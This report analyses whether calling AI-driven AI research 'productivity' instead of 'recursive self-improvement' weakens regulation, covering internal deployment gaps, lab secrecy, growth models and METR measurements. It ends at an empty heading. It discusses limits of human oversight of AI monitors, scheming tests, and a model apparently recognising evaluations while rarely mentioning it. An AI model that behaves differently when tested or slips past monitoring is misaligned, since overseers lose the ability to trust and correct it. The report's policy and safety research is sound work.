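# Does describing self-improving AI in industrial terms change how it is regulated?

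## What is being described, and in which words

Companies that build artificial intelligence now use their own models for much of the work of building new ones. At Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their competitors, models write code, run experiments and check results that go into later models, and staff often start working with a new model before the public can. An engineer may see this as a better tool, while someone thinking about the long term may see AI beginning to build its own successors. Computer scientists have discussed that prospect since the 1960s and now call it recursive self-improvement.

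The industrial description of this activity uses the language of tools, engineering, output and productivity. The self-improvement description presents the same activity as AI building its successors, with loss of human control as the main concern. Both are frames, meaning choices of words and emphasis that present the same facts in a particular light, and a person can accept every fact in one account and still prefer the other. Governments seldom regulate the tools that software engineers use, but they might well regulate a machine that designs more capable machines. One hypothesis is therefore that labs and governments may avoid oversight by talking about productivity instead of self-improvement. Several leading labs complicate this hypothesis by publicly using the words "recursive self-improvement" about their own work.

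### What AI research consists of

Suppose a team suspects that a model would get better at mathematics if it saw more worked proofs during training. Somebody has to choose that question over others, design a comparison to test it, write the code, gather the proofs, run the training on many chips while watching for crashes, and interpret the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in much the same way: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including coding and data collection), running experiments, and analysing results.

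AI has a part in every stage, but its role is largest in coding. It also generates training data, draws charts and picks out patterns across many runs. Monitoring large training runs involves a good deal of rule of thumb, and Chan and colleagues found little data about how well AI helps with it. Even choosing ideas is no longer purely human work. They cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), in some cases more accurately than human experts.

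Some of the more concrete testimony comes from a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported the findings the following January. One machine-learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company, one of the few that build the most capable models, was using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. The paper separates the typical tasks of research engineers, who write code, find bugs and keep experiments running, from those of research scientists, who form hypotheses and decide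 which ideas deserve computing power. At the time, AI helped most with the engineering.

By June 2026 the boundary between human and AI work had moved. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on its use of its Claude models, says that people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that large gaps remain in the judgement needed to choose goals. This is the company's own account, and how far automation has gone is disputed.

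### Terms that writers run together

This report defines automated AI research broadly, as any use of AI that speeds up the research and engineering that make AI systems more capable, from code assistance to full automation. Toner and colleagues use nearly the same definition. They don't separate AI that assists a researcher from AI that replaces one in part of the job, because real workflows mix the two. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a narrower term for AI systems designing and building more capable successors, which then do the same.

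In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

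An intelligence explosion is an outcome, and RSI is a process that might lead to it. Toner and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean that capabilities and their effects grow extremely rapidly because each improvement builds on the last. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define it mathematically as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. They also dispute Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen. In their models, research can get harder as the easy discoveries run out, and a shortage of chips, data or human labour can stall self-improvement, so a lab could automate all of its research and still see progress slow down. Progress could also feed on itself while people still held some of the jobs.

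In ordinary use these distinctions blur. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, with popularising the term RSI in the 2000s, and complain that people have since used it inconsistently. The widest definition they found, a technology that contributes to its own improvement, would fit almost any technology in human history. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says "we are not there yet". A month earlier, the Axios news column *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to AI that merely helps to speed up AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord uses it "very inclusively", for cases where humans still do most of the work. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI sees "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. Anthropic and OpenAI may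 agree on the facts and differ only in how they use the term.

Specialists also have trouble agreeing on what recursive self-improvement (RSI) means. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, recalls a working group that met in October 2026 to list the conditions under which RSI should go ahead, and soon found that it had to settle what the term meant. If it covers a much faster process in which humans still take some of the steps, Conitzer writes, that "already seems true today". Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found "self-improving" used both for a model that rereads its draft and fixes an error and for an agent that rewrites its own code. They distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system gets better against a fixed, external test, from open-ended RSI, in which the system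 also changes the test or the mechanism of improvement itself. Nearly all the papers concern the bounded kind, which Chen and colleagues call "already industrial practice". They warn, though, that the most advanced work goes on inside the frontier labs, and outsiders know only what those labs choose to publish about their practice.

### Two readings of the same gains

Toner and colleagues report that some observers see current automated AI research as the early stages of the feedback loop Good had in mind. Others see it as a mundane extension of software tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets.

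Even an exact measurement of an early, modest productivity gain would not show whether AI progress will accelerate or level off. Toner and colleagues sketch an "explosion" and a "fizzle" that begin identically, with AI doing a small share of the research and raising productivity by perhaps 20 per cent. In the explosion, better models take over more of the work, the boost grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold, and humans understand less and less of the process until they understand almost none of it. In the fizzle, AI also takes over more and more of the work, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off fairly early.

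The same beginning could also lead to two other outcomes. Work that AI cannot do may limit the pace of everything else. This is an example of Amdahl's law from computer science, which says that once some parts of a system run fast, the slow parts determine its speed. Or further progress may keep requiring new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make, in which case research could go very quickly with humans still at the centre of it.

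More evidence may not settle the matter either, because each camp at the workshop could account for evidence that the other saw as a refutation. When models fumbled with a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could point to a limit on their general intelligence, while an enthusiast could blame clumsy software that somebody would soon fix. When models took over a growing share of research tasks, an enthusiast could expect the rest to follow, while a sceptic could reply that those tasks were the easiest to specify and check. If the facts do not yet support one description over the other, habit, interest and audience can influence which words people choose.

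The participants broadly agreed that explosive scenarios are possible and justify preparation now. Some worries remain even on the mundane reading. Toner and colleagues argue that as AI does more of the research, people will probably understand and check less of it, and faster progress will leave them less time to respond to the results. Both effects grow with the degree of automation, whether or not an explosion occurs.

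### The reproduction number

The basic difference between the two readings is how much a system gains by putting its abilities back into improving itself. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, called this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and identified it as the key issue. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses a similar idea as a reproduction number, the further gain in AI research ability that one unit of such gain produces. An epidemic likewise grows if each case leads to more than one new case and dies out if each leads to fewer.

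Suppose a lab's new model raises its research ability by 10 per cent, and each gain leads to another gain r times as large in the next round. Adding the percentages instead of compounding them keeps the arithmetic simple. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and total 20 per cent. For any r below one, the total is 10 / (1 − r), so an r of 0.9 gives 100 per cent. If r is one, every round adds another 10 per cent and the total has no limit. If r is above one, each round adds more than the last.

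| r | Gain after 3 rounds | Gain after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5% | 20.0% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 27.1% | 65.1% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 30.0% | 100.0% | no limit |
| 1.1 | 33.1% | 159.4% | no limit |

A lab with an r of 0.9 is heading for a ceiling and a lab with an r of 1.1 is not, but after three rounds the first has gained 27 per cent and the second 33 per cent. Few measures of research productivity are good enough to distinguish these gains.

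Burtsev's own formula for the reproduction number is R = χa / σ, where a is the boost that better AI could in principle give to later research, χ is the share of that boost that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next model, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. The formula does not include money or staff, so in Burtsev's basic model a lab can speed up a great deal by spending more while its reproduction number stays below one. A lab whose number has just passed one may at first seem to be making only ordinary good progress.

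The number r can also fall. As research gets harder, σ rises and a period of self-amplifying progress can end without intervention, so the "no limit" in the table holds only if r stays constant. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, r rises modestly above one and drops back before AI reaches broadly human-level ability, though the lead gained in the meantime persists. Burtsev adds that if improvements spread easily between labs, r can be above one for the industry as a whole while it is below one for every individual lab. A regulator who examined the companies one at a time could miss that.

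Nobody has measured the number directly. Using a closely related model, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on an index of AI capability raised research productivity by 15 per cent. They put the increase since early 2025 at about 9 per cent per point, and this figure is probably rising.

### How wording could change regulation

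If a description alters oversight, it has to do so by some route, and at least three are plausible.

One way wording could affect regulation is through the law itself. Every duty in a law or policy has a trigger, the condition that brings it into force, such as a quantity of computing power, a capability, or a release to the public. If the trigger is a count of computations, what a company calls its work doesn't change the count. If the trigger is a phrase such as "recursive self-improvement", somebody has to judge whether the work fits, and current definitions would let that person include almost everything the labs do or almost nothing. However, gaps in the law are not in themselves evidence that wording matters. Toner and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act may not cover internal use outside the EU, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company before release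 or without any release, but such a gap could exist whatever the work was called.

Wording could also affect how a developer assesses itself. Several companies have published safety frameworks, which state which capabilities call for which safeguards. Toner and colleagues note that some of these frameworks already list automated AI research as a reason for stricter measures. The developer usually runs the tests and interprets its own threshold. A team that usually describes its model as making engineers faster may be slow to conclude that the model now does a researcher's job, even if no law applies and no one intends to mislead.

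The remaining way wording could affect regulation is by drawing attention. Toner and colleagues found that the idea that automating AI research could be hugely consequential was widespread among frontier developers but "almost unheard of" in many other circles. Describing this automation as machines that build their successors might lead to hearings, headlines and bills, whereas describing it in terms of output per engineer might keep the idea among developers, though lawmakers might respond to neither description.

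The rest of this report tests the legal route against statutes and bills, the self-assessment route against the labs' statements and thresholds, and the attention route against government programmes, studies of framing and the history of "gain of function", a disputed label for research that gives viruses new or enhanced abilities. The answers may differ by route. Wording could make no difference to any law now in force but still affect later ones, since lawmakers have to notice a problem before they draft anything about it.

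## The view that industrial language lets self-improving AI escape oversight

The argument that industrial language shields self-improving AI from oversight combines points that researchers and policy analysts have made separately, and no single author has made it in full. Most of these writers worry about automated AI research, internal use or secrecy, and say little about vocabulary, so the link between wording and a lack of oversight is the most speculative part of the argument.

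On this view, AI takes over research inside companies gradually, so no single event forces anyone to make a decision. At each stage, people can truthfully call the AI a better tool. Rules written for products and releases do not cover tools that a company uses only internally. By the time everybody agrees that AI is building its successors, the practice is normal and stopping it would be expensive. This can happen even if no lab lies or wants to avoid regulation.

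### Change without an event

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path in which AI would first make programmers faster, then handle parts of a project while people kept control of the overall direction, and eventually run whole research cycles alone. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. One scientist at a frontier company found the slow path reassuring because people could watch the change happen.

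The policy analyst Dean Ball is less confident that they would notice. In his February 2026 essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines a bystander who sees one car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300. The difference is enormous to anyone inside the car, but the bystander may just see two very fast cars. Ball expects that AI progress could likewise speed up dramatically and commentators would still conclude that the promised acceleration had never come.

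Recent figures suggest that the change can be quick without an obvious turning point. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's estimate that AI "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent six months earlier. "Leads" here means AI completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the result. An engineer whose work moved into this category would probably have noticed only that the tool needed less help.

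*AI Behind Closed Doors*, an earlier Apollo Research report (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), sorts internal use of AI by how much people delegate to it: answering an employee's questions, taking on part of a workstream, or acting as an independent worker. The same model could do all three in one office on the same day. Similarly, coding agents on sale to any software firm can accurately be called both better coding tools and steps towards AI that builds AI. *When AI starts writing itself*, a 2025 Transformer article, called them "incremental but meaningful steps" towards automated AI research, though their makers did not build them solely for that purpose.

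Companies also report this work in figures that fit the first description. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on productivity, the use of coding agents and the oversight of those agents, but neither has proposed a value at which the figures would trigger limits. Output per researcher can therefore keep rising without obliging anyone to act, unless a company decides it has reached a threshold in its own safety framework.

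### Rules that wait for a release

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that American and European rules for frontier AI carry over assumptions from ordinary product regulation. Lawmakers assumed that a developer finishes a system before using it, that the danger comes from outside use, and that duties should begin when the product reaches the market. A model that helps build the next model fits none of these assumptions well.

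Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January. In February the company trains it further every day, connects it to new tools and changes how it fits into the workflow. By March the system may be considerably more capable, but if the company's own criteria treat each change as immaterial, the company need not disclose anything before the next scheduled report. Wording could directly affect a legal duty here, because the duty depends on how the company characterises the changes.

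However, a rule that applies only on release would miss an internal system whatever it is called, and the gap is also too narrow to support the argument. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. California and New York have since passed laws that explicitly mention internal use. A defender of the escape view could reply that language helps keep the remaining gaps open, since a lawmaker who hears about a coding assistant has little reason to extend product rules to systems used inside the company. None of these authors tests this claim about lawmakers' attention.

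### Secrecy

Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced AI systems internally first, and perhaps never release them. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most expensive workers, so a model that can do their job may earn the lab more if it is used internally than if it is sold to customers. Releasing a model also helps competitors. If the first company to reach human-level AI can expect an insurmountable lead, it has good reason to keep its best systems, and any information about them, to itself.

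Outsiders might see little sign that an AI is speeding up its own development. Suppose that better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, and that using AI to do the research raises the yearly gain from threefold to ninefold. A year's progress at the old rate then takes six months, because two threefold gains make a ninefold one. The improvement is in software, so it doesn't require a conspicuous new data centre. Stix and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion of this kind "may not produce any externally visible warning shots".

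Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence that companies were already holding models back is weak. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it and kept Voice Engine, a speech model, for more than a year. It held them back partly for safety work, and Stix and colleagues commend its caution with Voice Engine. In 2025 many researchers also doubted that labs were hiding much. Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that makes training data for automating software engineering, told Transformer, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." Investors value a lab by its visible lead, which gives it a financial incentive not to hide its progress. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought replied that this incentive could change once internal systems were driving most of the progress.

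By November 2026 Davidson's concern looked more realistic. Pistillo and colleagues report that companies now acknowledge running tens of thousands of agents internally, and that these agents are the real frontier of AI capability. The companies' openness also complicates the argument, because secrecy and mild language are different ways of avoiding scrutiny. Companies that publish their agent numbers aren't hiding the practice, and if they were, they wouldn't need a euphemism for it. Pistillo and colleagues complain that disclosure is still voluntary and sporadic, with each company choosing its own measures, so governments can't tell how far any one lab has gone.

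Stix and colleagues addressed their recommendations mainly to the companies. They want safety frameworks to cover internal use and include tests for "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They also ask companies to set rules on who may use the most capable systems and for what, create internal oversight bodies, share key information with governments, and prepare emergency plans with them. A company could do all of this without calling its work recursive self-improvement.

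### The cost of turning back

As a lab automates more of its research, each remaining human task takes up a larger share of the total time. If automated work took no time, a lab that automated 5 per cent of its research would go about 5 per cent faster. Going from 90 to 95 per cent would double its speed, from ten times the original pace to twenty, because it would halve the work that still took time. In practice automated work does take time, so the gains are smaller, but the pattern is the same. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input.

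A lab under competitive pressure would therefore find the last human checks the most tempting to remove. A government that wanted to restore them would be asking for a much larger sacrifice than if it had acted at the beginning. Stix and colleagues already thought in 2025 that governments might have little time to intervene. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that a firm limit could hinder useful work if set too early and would be useless when people needed it if set too late.

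It is harder to show that industrial language lengthens the delay. High costs would discourage intervention even if everyone had said "recursive self-improvement" from the start. Industrial language would add to the delay only if a more strongly worded early warning would have led someone to act before intervention became expensive.

### Why it might be more than a faster tool

The argument also depends on the milder description leaving out something important. Lermen (2026) gives several reasons to think it does in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*. In the preprint's impact statement, Lermen explicitly asks researchers to see this automation as a separate safety problem rather than more of the same. Lermen does not accuse labs of choosing mild language to avoid regulation.

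One reason is the volume of work. Lermen imagines 10,000 AI researchers that each produce about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly a trillion a day in total. A thousand people who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week get through about 100 million words a day, averaged over the week, which is about one ten-thousandth of what the AI researchers produce. If AI output grows with the world's AI computing power, and that computing power doubles every seven months, then in four years the AI researchers would produce about a million times what the people could read. If it doubles every nine months instead, the gap would still grow about fortyfold over the same period.

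Nobody reads every thought of a human researcher either, so the comparison probably overstates how much people need to read. They could rely on summaries and samples, but then other AI systems would largely select what they read. Something like this already happens. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that, on the company's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and staff review about 50, or one in every one or two million of all transcripts. Human review can still be useful at this rate if the monitors flag the right cases, but people have little chance of finding what the monitors miss.

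Lermen's argument about speed is weaker. It assumes that AI research ability, C, grows in proportion to its current level: dC/dt = kC, where k is a constant. This gives exponential growth, C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ. But Lermen concedes that AI progress already looks exponential. Computing power doubles about every seven months, and the amount that algorithms need halves about every eight, so "effective compute", the product of the two, doubles every 3.7 months. The equation alone therefore doesn't distinguish automated research from what labs were already doing. Researchers who themselves become faster and more capable would be new, and the evidence for this would be doubling times that keep shrinking. Lermen's simple model also assumes that AI overcomes shortages of data and hardware, slow experiments and diminishing returns to ideas, which sceptics dispute.

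The most distinctive reason for this view is that AI speeds up research with easily scored results more than it speeds up alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. A lab can score code or mathematics automatically and train a model on the results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the best publicly reported scores rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to above 85 per cent by early 2026. Alignment is harder to score because honesty is hard to measure and a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's study of its Mythos Preview model, in which probes of the model's internal activity found signs of such recognition in 29 per cent of transcripts, though the model mentioned it in only about 1 per cent.

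Some alignment work has measurable goals, and Anthropic has run AI agents on one such problem, so the imbalance is a matter of degree. If it is large, it also undermines the answer to the reading problem, because people would need trustworthy AI monitors to oversee the research, and building those monitors is itself alignment research. Measuring output per engineer would not detect this, since output could rise quickly while safety work fell further behind.

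### Looking for a signal

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is trying to supply the missing decision point through its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. It expects recursive self-improvement (RSI) to emerge through many compounding improvements rather than "a single breakthrough moment". The initiative, which has an initial grant of $875,000, wants to work with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies to find usable risk thresholds, set out how monitoring should lead to stronger action, and write guidance on managing the risk. In its first article, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

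The institute calls RSI a significant security risk and finds broad agreement on that, but no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. People can evidently use the alarming description without agreeing on when to act. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball criticises people who try to "erase all strangeness" from events, but he also sees some value in plain language. He opposes panic and thinks officials should handle the problem with familiar tools such as independent audits. Describing the work in dull terms could make it easier to regulate.

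### What would show the view to be right or wrong

If labs knowingly benefit from industrial language, we would expect them to use milder words with regulators than with investors. A fair test would compare how one company describes the same work to both audiences at about the same time. Milder language to regulators would not be enough to confirm the view, because the company might be describing its work accurately to them and exaggerating to investors. Its technical reports could help show which account was distorted. Equally strong language to both audiences would count against the view. Some evidence already counts against it. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief executive told the United Nations Security Council that AI could "move so fast that people can no longer follow what's happening".

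If this view is right, legal coverage would also depend on wording. Two companies that use the same model in the same way would have different duties if one called it an engineering tool and the other called it self-improving AI. Where a duty depends on a judgement, such as whether a change is "material", the view can be tested by checking whether companies that describe their systems more modestly report less.

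The view also implies that work receives less review after someone renames it. Showing this would require cases in which the label changed but the work stayed much the same, as may have happened in parts of virus research. A fall in reviews would be weak evidence if the rules, the budget or the experiments had changed at the same time. The view would be much weaker if reviewers kept examining the same projects under the new name, even if companies had chosen that name hoping for less scrutiny.

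## The views that industrial language is accurate or makes little difference

There are two replies to the argument that industrial language helps self-improving AI escape oversight. The first is that the industrial description is accurate. On this view, AI research is mostly software engineering, which AI speeds up, and "recursive self-improvement" is an inflated name that helps companies raise money and would lead to bad laws. The second is that the name hardly matters, because oversight depends on what triggers legal duties, what companies and governments want, what goes wrong, and whether outsiders can check what labs do. A person can hold either view without the other. For example, someone who thinks "recursive self-improvement" is the right term may still doubt that using it would change any law.

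### Many tools and no single "self"

Eric Drexler, an engineer whose early work was on nanotechnology, accepts that AI speeds up its own development. But in AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler rejects the usual picture, a "legacy view" in which one system rewrites itself into a superintelligence, and points instead to the many specialised tools that researchers use. One example is automatic differentiation. Training a neural network requires calculating how a small change in each of its internal numbers would alter its errors. Researchers used to derive the formulas by hand for every new family of models, which was slow and error-prone. The software library Theano and its successors automated this work and opened the field to many more people.

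Other tools have made other steps more efficient. For example, better methods of searching for good training settings often need a tenth as much computation as trying every combination. Many of these tools are AI systems, and the research they assist improves them in turn. This creates a loop, but it runs through people and many separate products. Drexler writes that removing one bottleneck brings a modest gain, while removing all of them would mean a revolution.

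Drexler objects to the word "self", but he doesn't expect slow progress. He calls the comprehensive automation of research tasks "a question of timelines, not outcomes" and expects superintelligence to emerge from networks of such tools.

Dean Ball, the policy analyst who compared AI progress to a speeding car, also describes the daily work plainly in Hyperdimensional. He says most of it is a laborious search for small gains, such as a change to a model's architecture, a cleaner dataset or better software for running experiments. He cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says such gains let a lab get about four times as much from the same computing power each year. Automated researchers might raise that yearly gain by a fifth, double it or multiply it by ten, depending on how many good ideas human researchers have missed, but the daily work would look equally routine in each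 case.

In the Hard Fork podcast episode *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (May 2026), the hosts asked Pichai, Google's chief executive, whether labs could safely build AI that rapidly improves itself. He gave a short version of the argument that industrial language is accurate. He said that a Google coding tool can already build a simple operating system in 12 hours, work that would take a person thousands of hours, and that progress is "a continuum". He did not think the labs had reached recursive self-improvement as people usually describe it.

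Two of Pichai's other answers make this harder to treat as neutral description. He said that a responsible lab approaching RSI would consult widely outside the company, so a company's view of where it is on the continuum affects when it starts consulting. On artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can, he said that in his position "the language I choose to use might be different than other people". A continuum also doesn't rule out regulation, since drink-driving laws set a limit on blood alcohol, which varies continuously too.

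This reply reflects the broader outlook of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies, and that governments should make society more resilient instead of restricting who may develop AI.

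The argument that adoption is slow applies better to hospitals and courts than to AI labs, which build the tools themselves and can start using them the same day. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who is himself wary of alarm, notes in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026) that the few organisations now using thousands of agents at once to improve their own work are the frontier labs. The usual obstacles to adopting a new technology are therefore weakest where the technology could contribute to its own development.

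### Marketing and bad law

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, days after confidentially filing for a stock-market listing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes two academics who doubted the message. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, thought that more AI-written code showed a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train". *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who saw some marketing but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". In September, after OpenAI published two pieces about recursive self-improvement (RSI), one of which didn't expand the abbreviation, Willison (2026), a software developer's weblog, called the term "their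 new AGI".

If the critics are right, the labs' incentives are the opposite of what the escape hypothesis assumes, because dramatic language, not dull language, attracts investors. *RSI Is the New AGI* also cites an analyst who observed that the latest batch of very large early investments went to start-ups working on self-improvement. But a company can profit from saying something true, and the timing of Anthropic's essay is not evidence about its accuracy.

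The critics have a stronger case against the numbers. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but conceded that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Code per engineer is an industrial measure, yet Anthropic used it to support the self-improvement description, so the two vocabularies can't be neatly separated into a modest one and an alarming one.

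Lambert is more worried about the consequences of exaggeration. He recalls that loud safety debates in 2023 and 2024 put the future of open-source AI in doubt, and that the main risks under discussion did not arrive on the predicted schedule. Similar worries lead DeepLearning.AI to argue that governments should regulate dangerous applications and let companies improve the underlying technology as fast as they can. This rule makes sense if the danger comes from what customers do with AI. But a model that helps build its successor inside a lab is not an application in that sense, so the rule would exempt the activity in dispute. Whether that activity should be exempt depends partly on what the models can do.

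### What the models can and can't do

In February 2026 Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that models were arguably better at coding than many human researchers but less reliable at running experiments over several days. They were weakest at generating interesting hypotheses and research agendas, where they "often fall down altogether". But Ball questioned whether they needed to be good at this, since a researcher with a promising idea could have many automated junior researchers test variations of it.

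The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with tasks that would take people far longer and some that were more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than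 at coding.

Outside checks have supported the trend more strongly than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical, by about as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 10 hours could then mean anything from about 4 to 23 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time too.

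Equal multiples of human time also differ in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons reflected a smaller gain in ability than the multiple suggests. This is a weaker reason to discount growth beyond 30 minutes.

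The kind of task is a more serious limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, which usually involves other people and goals that no program can score. Agents score substantially lower when METR judges their work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. Newsroom America reports that for one of the open-ended tasks in the November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. For another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, was not surprised. Labs improve models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and that is difficult when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with a new research direction.

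### From single tasks to the pace of progress

The sceptics argue that, because of bottlenecks, success on separate tasks may add little to overall speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that overall speed at one lab. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks with the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main calculation, in which an index of benchmark scores grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.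 Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. News reports tended to leave out the qualification about well-specified tasks. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year before.

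This effect is much larger than the mundane reading would lead most people to expect, but a speed that has doubled will not necessarily keep rising. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, grants that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the effect is too weak to sustain itself. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. If "strength" means the reproduction number, the current value is 0.1 to 0.2, and an initial gain of 10 per cent would eventually grow to between 11 and 12.5 per cent. The rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, which put the effect at 9 where 15 was necessary, implies a reproduction number of 0.6 and an eventual gain of 25 per cent. That is much closer to the value of one at which the loop would sustain itself, but still below it.

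Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, less than six weeks before METR published its finding on Anthropic. Naam's estimate of the loop may still be right, since a lab can speed up once and then hold the new pace. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. Nobody has yet shown whether the labs' acceleration is compounding or was a single step.

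The industrial description is a fair account of what AI does inside the labs day to day, but a poor guide to how fast the results are now arriving. Current systems do not yet meet Anthropic's strict definition of "recursive self-improvement", which requires that humans play no part in the loop, and some of the people most worried about it agree. In February a commenter from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects an intelligence explosion, wrote under Ball's second essay that AI was speeding up research by less than 50 per cent and that the explosion would come at around full automation. Someone can therefore accept the industrial description of today's work and still worry about next year's.

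### Checking what labs do, whatever they call it

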